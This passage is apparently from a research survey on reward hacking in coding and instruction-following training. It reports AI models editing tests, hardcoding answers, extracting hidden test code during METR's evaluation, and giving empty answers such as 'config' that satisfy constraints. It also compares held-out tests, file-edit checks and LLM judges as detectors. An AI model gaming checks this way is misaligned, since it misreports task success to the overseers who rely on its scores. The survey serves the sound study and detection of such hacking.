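Almost any held-out list exposes this version, since it returns 5 for all of them.

If the policy can edit the tests, or the program that runs them, it can make any submission pass, even a function that doesn't work. Held-out tests that developers store and run out of the policy's reach will catch a broken function, but they won't reveal the tampering if the function is correct.

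A function can also return the right number for every list and still be bad code. Suppose it reads a list that a user typed by running the text as a program. It will pass any number of further tests with ordinary lists, but a user who types a command instead can make the computer run it. Only a test with hostile input would reveal this. Tests also can't detect code that is correct but hard to maintain, such as forty nested conditions in place of a loop, because its output is right. Stroebl and colleagues measured readability separately from test results.

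Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, compared two checkers on 20 short programs, of which 16 were wrong. The first checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted all 20 programs. The second added hidden tests and looked only at the values that the functions returned, and it accepted only the 4 correct programs. The wrong programs were examples of faults that the second checker was built to detect, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it would judge programs written by a policy.

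### Adding more tests

The obvious remedy for too few tests is to write more. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, by a factor of 80. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the largest resulting drop in models' pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. The project also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. It raised the average number of tests per problem in a second benchmark, MBPP, from 3.1 to 105.4.

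*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used the two sets of MBPP tests to measure how the missing tests affect training. Five runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward. Five matching runs used the additional tests instead. The paper then used the additional tests to score all the policies on 292 held-out problems.

During training, the policies rewarded by the original tests earned 8.37 points more than the others. On the held-out problems they ended 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Both groups scored 2 to 3 points higher than the untrained model on held-out MBPP problems. The extra training reward therefore came with no detectable gain or loss in ability.

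The wrong programs that the original tests rewarded had ordinary bugs, like the function that starts from 0, and were not a result of overoptimization. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another, and a search for signs of hacking found none.

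The additional tests were also unreliable. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed them, but an audit under written rules confirmed only 47.6% of these as wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In the other cases, the tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem ruled out, accepted only one of several conventions, or hit a resource limit. The confirmed share was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as the audit allowed for more faults in the tests. Repeating the experiment with two other model families gave shares of 45% and 63%. Counting every failure on the additional tests as a wrong program would have given about twice as many wrong programs as there were in the main experiment.

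Having a language model write the extra tests doesn't solve this problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair faulty suites rejected the correct solution.

It is fairly easy to predict which problems have tests that will reward buggy programs. For each MBPP problem, the leaky-test study sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the corresponding share during training. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the rewards given to programs that fail the additional tests.

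These policies had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and could not edit the tests. The finding that weak tests did little harm may not hold for a stronger policy, or for one that can edit them.

### Telling a hack from a bug

A program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones may contain a bug or a hack, and the test results look the same either way. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the two can't be confused. The model has to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 14, it could write 2 + 3 × 4. The model writes its expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test.

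The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses each of the original numbers exactly once. Because the unmodified test checks exactly these conditions, a wrong expression can pass only if the model has changed something in the files other than the expression. Every output with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 can therefore be identified as a hack without a judge.

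OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the example solutions in the experiment mentioned earlier and occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, so 1.2% of the solutions contained hacks without anyone planting them. Khalifa and colleagues kept every example that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, and this kept the hacks too. When they filtered by the true reward instead, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared.

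The exact measure also showed which kind of tampering each model had learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on the o4-mini examples, hacked 96.3% of the problems by changing the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack during reinforcement learning without seeing the examples, hacked 60.7% by changing the target to a value it could reach.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused the task with hacks in 10% of the examples. A policy rewarded only for passing the test again quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from the examples, brought accuracy close to that of a policy trained on the true reward, with very little hacking. This presumably worked because 90% of the examples were honest.

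When Khalifa and colleagues moved to ordinary programming, they could no longer measure hacking exactly. They tested the trained models on HumanEval, with up to three tests per problem visible and the rest hidden. A failure on the hidden tests could now be an ordinary bug, so they used an LLM judge to look for hacks. They gave the judge, GPT-5 nano, each program and both sets of tests, and asked whether the program copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers.

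Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share the judge classified as hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither model could have learned this trick from the arithmetic task, where hacking meant changing files.

The judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

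kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge this reliable could be wrong about the exact rates, but its errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase unless they became much more common on the trained models' programs.

### Three detectors compared with human review

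*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) ran several detectors on the same programs. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each in a folder with most of its tests and the program that ran them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers held out up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents.

The main comparison covers three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People reviewed 27 cases, including everything a detector had flagged as a possible hack. They counted hardcoded answers and hostile changes to the tests as hacks, but put heuristic solutions in a separate category. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones.

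The table gives each detector's record, calculated from the published tables.

| Detector | Hacks found | False alarms | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests, all three agents | 7 of 14 | 4 honest programs | 4 that passed every test, 3 that failed visible tests |
| File-edit detection, all three agents | 1 of 14 | 5 or 6 harmless deletions | 13 that left the test files alone |
| GPT-5 as judge, Codex and Claude Code only | 9 of 11 | 3 | 2, on a problem with a wrong test |

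(For Codex and Claude Code, the paper's text gives 12 hacks, but its tables add up to 11.)

Held-out tests missed half of the hacks, partly because researchers usually look for programs that pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. This misses failed attempts to cheat. On three problems with sound tests, Claude hardcoded answers to only a few of the tests, and at least two of these programs also failed the visible tests. In one other case, Gemini changed the program that ran the tests but then submitted a correct solution, which had no wrong behaviour for a test to detect.

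Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed every held-out test. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they shared its gaps. In the running example, if nobody at LiveCodeBench thought to test negative numbers, holding out a random 30% of the tests won't create such a test.

Of the four honest programs that raised false alarms, three were too slow and one did not handle an unusual input. Each failed only one held-out test.

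File-edit detection found Gemini's change, which the other two methods could not have found because the judge saw only the problem and the final program. Gemini also deleted test files after its correct solutions had passed, apparently to tidy up, and the detector flagged those deletions too, since it shows only that a file changed and not the reason.

The judge did best on the 145 problems with sound tests. On these, GPT-5 caught every hack that the other judges, the held-out tests or the file check had found, and it wrongly flagged one honest program with an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. These error counts may be too low, because people did not systematically review the programs that no detector had flagged. There were also too few hacks to rank the better judges.

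On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem, and the judges did worse. One problem had an incorrect test. A similar error would be a visible test that gives 2 as the largest number in the list 7, 2. An agent might write a correct function and add a line that returns 2 for this list. The human reviewers counted this kind of special case as a hack because it passes the test by violating the problem's definition. GPT-5 had not seen the tests, so it could take the extra line for an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues call the case debatable. Showing the judge the tests, as Khalifa and colleagues did, should make such cases easier to recognize, but people would still have to decide whether to call them hacks.

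The judge's good record contrasts with Zhou's result on LiveCodeBench, where a model accepted 45% of its own failing programs. Zhou's judge was much smaller and had a harder task. To decide whether a program works, a judge has to trace the algorithm on inputs it must come up with itself, whereas it can spot a list of fixed answers by reading the code.

Gabor and colleagues trusted GPT-5 enough to use it as a judge without held-out tests in a wider comparison of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Hacking rates fell over successive Anthropic reasoning models, but any hacks GPT-5 missed in the newer models' programs would also lower those models' measured rates. They add that hacking may have moved to harder problems than those tested.

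### Larger codebases

Contest problems suit a judge because the whole program fits in one short file. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also tested judges on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported faults in real software projects with many files.

To know for certain which runs were hacks, the researchers changed tests to contradict the task and told the models to follow the task. For the running example, they might change the first test to require that the largest number in 3, 1, 2 is 2. A correct function now fails, so a program that passes must have broken the instructions. The pass rate is then the hacking rate, with no need for a judge or held-out tests. The researchers also ran each altered SWE-bench test on the original correct fix and discarded the test if the fix still passed.

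LLM judges detected 86% to 89% of the hacks on the altered LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the altered SWE-bench tasks. The size of the SWE-bench projects is a plausible reason. A hack in one of many files can look like a reasonable part of the repair, and detecting it requires understanding what the rest of the software does.

Some of the difference may come from the definition of a hack. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* consist of correcting a wrong test, which developers might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. If a judge labels such a correction harmless, it is counted as a missed hack. These misses would lower the detection rate most where models edit tests most often.

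The hacking rates also varied widely with the setting. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench problems. On another set of LiveCodeBench problems, stricter instructions reduced its hacking rate from 92% to 1%. These rates apply to one model under particular instructions, and GPT-5 is no longer recent.

Restricting models' access to the tests did more to prevent tampering than detection did. Hiding the tests reduced successful hacking on SWE-bench to nearly zero but made the models worse at the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored their ordinary performance and stopped them from changing the tests, but it did not stop them from writing programs that recognized the tested inputs and treated them differently.

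Later detectors have not solved the problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes a 2026 benchmark of artificial hacks by coding agents. An LLM judge scored 0.45 on it when reading one run at a time and 0.63 when it could compare ten. The score is a macro-F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are right, then averages the result over categories. A perfect detector scores 1. Scores on the hacks that the benchmark classes as semantic stayed between 0 and 0.4.

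### Judges that can see the held-out score

Some hacks exploit the data rather than the tests. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, each row of data might come from a particular device, and every device adds its own fixed amount to the value the agent must predict. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can average a device's known values instead of predicting from the measurements. These averages are useless on the held-out data, where all the devices are new.

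Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged every run and agreed on 93.6% of them. Two judges flagging runs at random at the same rates would have agreed on about half, so their kappa was 0.872. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a model family with no agent in the test, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of the runs and with Claude on 93.5%. It flagged 59.5% of all runs, close to the first two judges' average of 57.1%. Neither of the first two was detectably more lenient towards agents from its own family.

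This agreement does not show that the judges could have found the hacks by reading the code. They received the held-out scores as evidence, and their instructions treated a solution with the planted gap between its public and held-out scores as a hack. Two judges could therefore agree just by comparing those scores. Prasad and colleagues describe the match between verdicts and score gaps as a check on coherence, not independent validation.

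The judges agreed least on a task with random labels, where no honest method could beat 50%. One judge flagged 11.7% of these runs and the other 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. Agents often read the test labels while exploring but then submitted a solution that did not use them. The judges' instructions did not count this as reward hacking, and deciding whether a solution had used the labels took some interpretation.

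On the two tasks that asked for a numerical prediction, a rule that flagged any drop from the public score to the held-out score would have flagged 72% of the runs that the judges considered honest. Their median drop was only 0.012, compared with 1.005 for the runs judged to be hacks, so a useful rule would have needed to account for the size of the drop.

### When to run the program and when to read it

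If the tests are sound, running a program is a better way to find wrong behaviour than reading it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a side experiment in which judges read programs that had passed the original MBPP tests and tried to separate wrong programs from right ones without running anything. On programs by two of the small trained policies, GPT-5.6 reached an AUC of 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89.

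DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC was only 0.62 on programs it had written itself, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64 on its own. Leniency towards their own work does not seem to be the main reason, because their scores also stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 when they judged each other's programs. The likelier explanation is that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see. Even these low scores may overstate how well the judges find bugs, since they could come partly from recognizing which problems have weak tests. The evidence covers two authors and one benchmark, but it suggests that reading code becomes less useful for finding bugs as the models that write it improve, whereas a test with a negative number catches the function that starts from 0 regardless of which model wrote it.

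Reading is better than testing for finding out how a program reached its outputs and what the agent was trying to do. Only a reader could identify Claude's heuristic solutions that passed every test, or its failed attempts to hard-code answers. In *BAITBENCH*, a further judge read the runs that both main judges had called hacks and concluded that six of the seven agents had recognized the shortcut in at least 88% of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the method's validity in 34.7% of its hacks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1%. The held-out score can't distinguish an agent that knew it was cheating from one that didn't, but no independent evidence confirms the judge's conclusions about what the agents knew.

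Comparing the files before and after a run detects tampering more reliably than unit tests or an LLM judge. In Countdown-Code, this comparison finds every hack. But in projects where agents have legitimate reasons to edit tests, someone has to read the changes to decide which were dishonest.

Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter, so that the judge reads only the programs that fail them. This saves money in a large study, and test results are harder than a judge's verdict to manipulate with text that an agent plants in its code. But in their own data, a filter that kept only programs that passed the visible tests and failed the held-out ones would have removed half of the hacks. To measure how often agents hack, a researcher also has to show the judge a sample of the programs the filter removes.

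All three of Gabor and colleagues' detectors would probably have missed the version of the function that runs a user's text as a program. It returns the right number for every list and doesn't touch the test files, and their judge's instructions cover fixed answers and access to the tests but not security. A judge instructed to look for unsafe code might well catch it, but that would be a separate measurement and would need its own comparison with human reviewers.

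## Checkable constraints: obeying the letter of an instruction

A unit test at least runs the code that the user asked for, whereas a program that counts the words in a recipe doesn't check whether the text is a recipe. In most of the earlier experiments, an LLM judge supplied the reward and a checker exposed the hacking. With constraints, the checker usually supplies the proxy reward, and most of the evidence of hacking comes from judges.

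### From an instruction to a program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the original benchmark of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has about 500 prompts, each containing one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear three times. Zhou and colleagues chose instructions that a program can verify, to avoid relying on human raters or LLM judges.

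Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example of what can go wrong. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells 25 more. The prompt asks which cut maximizes the daily profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least 5 times, four other keywords, and at least 6 highlighted sections. A simplified checker might look like this:

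```python
import re

def reward(answer):
    text = answer.lower()
    keywords = ["call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder"]
    checks = [
        len(text.split()) >= 972,
        text.count("interview") >= 5,
        all(k in text for k in keywords),
        len(re.findall(r"\*[^*]+\*", answer)) >= 6,
    ]
    return sum(checks) / len(checks)
```

The right answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The trained policy instead wrote the five required words in bold over and over, which passes all four tests if the words are repeated enough times.

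The checker has small bugs, such as matching "call" inside "basically", but even a perfect checker would accept the repeated words because they satisfy every constraint as written. Grading against an answer key would rule them out, but most requests with constraints ask for something that has no key, such as an essay or an explanation.

### What training on constraints does

Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models did well on IFEval's 25 types of constraint but poorly on new ones. They therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. They wrote another 29 types for training.

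Their main policy was an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through DPO. They trained it further with GRPO, rewarding it for each constraint it satisfied. Its score on IFEval, whose constraint types were also in the training data, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. On IFBench it rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

The policy had trained on at least one of the IFBench constraints, putting a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and on constraints similar to several others. Some of the IFEval gain may also come from sharpening, as in Wang's runs. *VerIF* (2025) reports that giving two models 64 attempts per prompt instead of one raised their IFEval scores by over 20%, so they could already produce many passing answers.

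Answers to ordinary requests got worse after training. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the Tülu policy fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on benchmarks with exact answers barely changed, and GSM8K went from 84.3% to 83.2%. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the IFEval and IFBench answers from 1 to 10 against the prompts with their constraints removed. On both benchmarks, it gave higher ratings to the answers written before training.

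*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in five training runs with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average rating given by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.5 to 3.0. One prompt asked what a Python function does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. Before training, the model gave a three-sentence explanation that passed. After training, its whole answer was "config", which also passed.

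Some much larger models also give such answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained a topic well when given only the request, and three LLM judges gave the answer an average score of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4. The checker passed this answer, but the judges' average fell to 2.00. Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

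### Combining the two signals

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model to the checker. An answer that satisfied at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly that model's average, and lost half a point if not. After 1,100 steps, the policy scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench. It recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench.

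The combined reward can still favor empty answers. Suppose a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point. A good answer that satisfies it gets 2, an empty answer that satisfies it gets 0.5, and a good answer that breaks it gets 0. If no answer in a group is both good and compliant, the empty compliant answers get the highest reward, and GRPO's scaling reinforces them as strongly as it would without the reward model.

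In Yoon and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening the KL penalty enough to restore the judge's rating left a gain of only 0.8 points in prompts passed.

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no judge. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x)

The checker measures the first factor, whether the answer satisfies the constraint. The usual reward leaves out the second factor, how likely the answer would be if the user had made the same request without the constraint. "Config" would be a very unlikely reply to someone who had asked only for an explanation.

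Their method, CALIF, estimates the second factor as the answer's average log-probability per token under the untrained policy. Before training, that policy answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it, and the values for these two answers set a lower and an upper bound. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its value falls between the bounds. If the value is below the lower bound, the answer gets only the checker's reward, and if it is above the upper bound, the answer gets nothing.

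The upper bound is needed because repetitive text is also very probable. The table compares CALIF with a simpler bonus that always increases with the answer's probability, using Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench.

| Reward | Prompts passed | GPT-5.6 Sol's rating | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
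| Constraints plus simple bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

CALIF preserved the rating but kept only about a third of the gain in prompts passed. Across all five models, it kept 7.7 of 18.0 points. The real loss may be smaller, because the score for training on constraints alone counts answers like "config" as successes.

When Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus for a judge's approval, the policies passed fewer prompts than with CALIF in all four comparisons but got higher quality ratings in three. The judges that supplied the reward had the same instructions as the judge that rated quality, so the higher ratings may partly reflect preferences the judges share.

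*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined a rubric, an overall rating and programmed checks in one reward. All four of its policies improved, by 3.4 to 7.9 points on IFBench and by 2.9 to 20.4 points on a creative-writing benchmark. The IFBench gain is better evidence because an LLM judge grades the creative writing, and a judge also supplied much of the reward.

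Training with a judge can improve constraint following even without a checker. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports large gains on IFEval from training on checklists that a language model graded, though training on the rule-based checker still gave the highest score, 88.9%.

### Lost quality or the judge's taste?

Neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report human ratings of the answers. People checked that IFBench's constraints suited its prompts, but only LLM judges measured the fall in quality.

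Those judges rated each answer against the request alone, which can penalize a policy for following an instruction. For example, one IFBench instruction reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." A policy that obeys it prints only that sentence, and a judge that sees only the request should give that answer the lowest rating.

Yoon and colleagues' results make it possible to separate this effect from a real loss. On prompts that a model passed both before and after training on constraints alone, its rating fell by an average of 1.26 points. Both answers satisfied the same constraint, so the constraint can't explain the difference. On prompts that the model passed only after training, the rating fell by 2.05 points, and some of that drop may come from obeying the constraint. With CALIF, the drop on these prompts was only 0.28, although CALIF's policies passed fewer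 prompts and perhaps easier ones.

A preference for long answers doesn't explain the ratings either. Training on constraints alone made the answers much shorter, but in the table the policy with the longest answers got the lowest rating.

The log-probabilities, which involve no judge, also fell. An average of −1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%, and −5.91 to 0.3%. But this measure can't replace a quality rating, because the repetitive answers scored better on it than the untrained policy's answers did.

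*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to count answers that lack real content. Its trap instructions invite a shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a program checks whether the answer just copies "<<title>>". Other programs look for dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The traps don't affect the reward, so the policy has no incentive to avoid them.

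Policies took the shortcut on 14.53% of the trap prompts, and on 7.60% when the training reward also required an LLM judge to agree that the answer met the user's intent. Programs detected the shortcuts, so these rates confirm without a judge that policies take them and that adding a judge to the reward can reduce them. The programs detect only the patterns that Guo and colleagues listed, and the rate on trap prompts doesn't show how often the same policy would give empty answers to ordinary prompts.

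Anyone who reads "config" can see that the policy has stopped answering the question. Without human ratings, we are less certain how much worse the average answer became, or how many users would accept a less informative answer in return for exact compliance.

### Finding bugs in a checker before training

A checker can also fail to enforce the letter of an instruction. Ray looks for such bugs by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs, here mostly wrong outputs of known kinds. Ray runs a lenient and a strict version of the checker on each input and lists the inputs that only the lenient version accepts.

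One experiment used tool calls, the short structured texts with which a model operates other software. Suppose a user wants lunch with Ana in the calendar for Friday, and the model writes:

```json
{"tool": "schedule_event", "title": "Lunch with Ana", "day": "Monday"}
```

A checker that looks only for the required fields would accept this call. Ray started with such a checker, added one rule at a time, and counted how many of 500 wrong calls it still accepted.

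| Rule added | Wrong calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool is the right one | 374 |
| The values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The output contains nothing but the call | 0 |

The rule about values removed the most errors. Applying it requires knowing what the user wanted, because checking the format can't reveal that Monday is the wrong day.

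Ray also tested jsonschema, an existing program that checks the structure of such texts. It accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero is therefore meaningful only if the checker can parse the outputs.

Ray planted the bugs and chose inputs that would trigger them, so the counts do not measure how common such bugs are in real checkers. In another test, a search with access only to the reward found an exploit within two tries in 98 of 100 trials. Random guessing would do as well if 87% of the candidates were exploits, because 1 − 0.13² is also about 98%. Fuzzing would not have flagged "config" either, since the strictest possible checker for that constraint accepts it.

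### Exact checks and a judge in one verifier

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends using the checker to enforce every exact rule and counting a judge's score only when the output passes. Otherwise, the judge's partial credit can reinforce outputs with fatal errors.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) splits the checking in a similar way. The benchmark has 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with email, chats and a calendar. For each task, people recorded the shortest sequence of actions that change something, such as sending an email. A program checks the exact details, including which email the agent replied to and whether it acted in the right order and on time. An LLM judge compares free text, such as the body of an email, with the recorded version.

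The researchers tested this verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They compared it with the same language model judging everything alone. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted runs that were successes | Failed runs accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and judge | 98% | 99% | under 1% |
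| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | about a third |

This is strong human evidence for combining the two on ordinary runs. However, an agent fails the exact checks if it sends the right message through a different app from the one in the recorded solution.

Training exposed a weakness in an early version of the verifier. In search tasks, the final message to the user is the only action that counts, so the result depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code. When a user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, the judge accepted a message that announced a result, followed it with a long, convoluted series of nested conditions, and never named a contact.

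Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to every task. They report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in later runs, but give no rates from before or after. A style check can reject a message that contains code, but not a fluent one that names the wrong contact. The judge still has to catch that error by comparing the message with the recorded answer. The earlier GAIA benchmark matched final answers exactly instead of using a judge.

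## Frontier systems: test scores reread by people and models

In a small experiment, researchers can choose the reward, repeat the run and compare it with a control. Outsiders can't do this with the largest models, which are expensive to train and whose developers publish little about the rewards they used. Most outside evidence of hacking therefore comes from testing finished models. A program scores the tests, and then people or other models read some of the outputs to check the scores. This evidence covers much longer and more realistic tasks than school arithmetic, and models capable enough to break into the systems that test them.

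### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It has estimated this time for more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need much less time.

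As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model attempts each task six times and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and H is the 50% time horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)ᵇ]

where b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Before fitting the curve, METR looks for reward hacks. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The automatic score stands if nobody flags the run.

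This procedure failed in June 2026. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, more often than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

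The time horizon depends on how METR counts these runs.

| Runs with detected cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose that in six attempts at a 20-hour task, a model succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and passes by cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR discards those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats in all six attempts, the rate is 0% or 100%, depending on how cheating is counted, and discarding the runs leaves no data. This happened with several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating Sol's time horizon.

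METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, which rules out the two larger figures. The smallest is within the range, but any cheating the reviewers missed counted as success and raised the estimate. Runs where they caught cheating counted as failures, which lowered the estimate if the model could have solved the task without cheating. Discarding those runs doesn't solve the problem, because a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, and the remaining runs then make it look too capable.

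METR therefore used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, by the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR has since added new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its evaluations from November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and that models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests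 that even frontier models can be poor judges where no checker is available. Longer tasks let METR measure a wider range, but its reviewers still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

A model can also get the wrong score without cheating, because the tests are faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Its patch (its proposed change to the code) has to pass tests that the model can't see, many of which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix.

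OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.
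- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had not asked for. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once and the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated for the whole benchmark. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 often failed, and models usually pass lenient tests.

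OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

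The two reviews differed most on tests that were too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An AI reviewer may therefore be least reliable at finding the tests that would let an incomplete repair or a hack pass.

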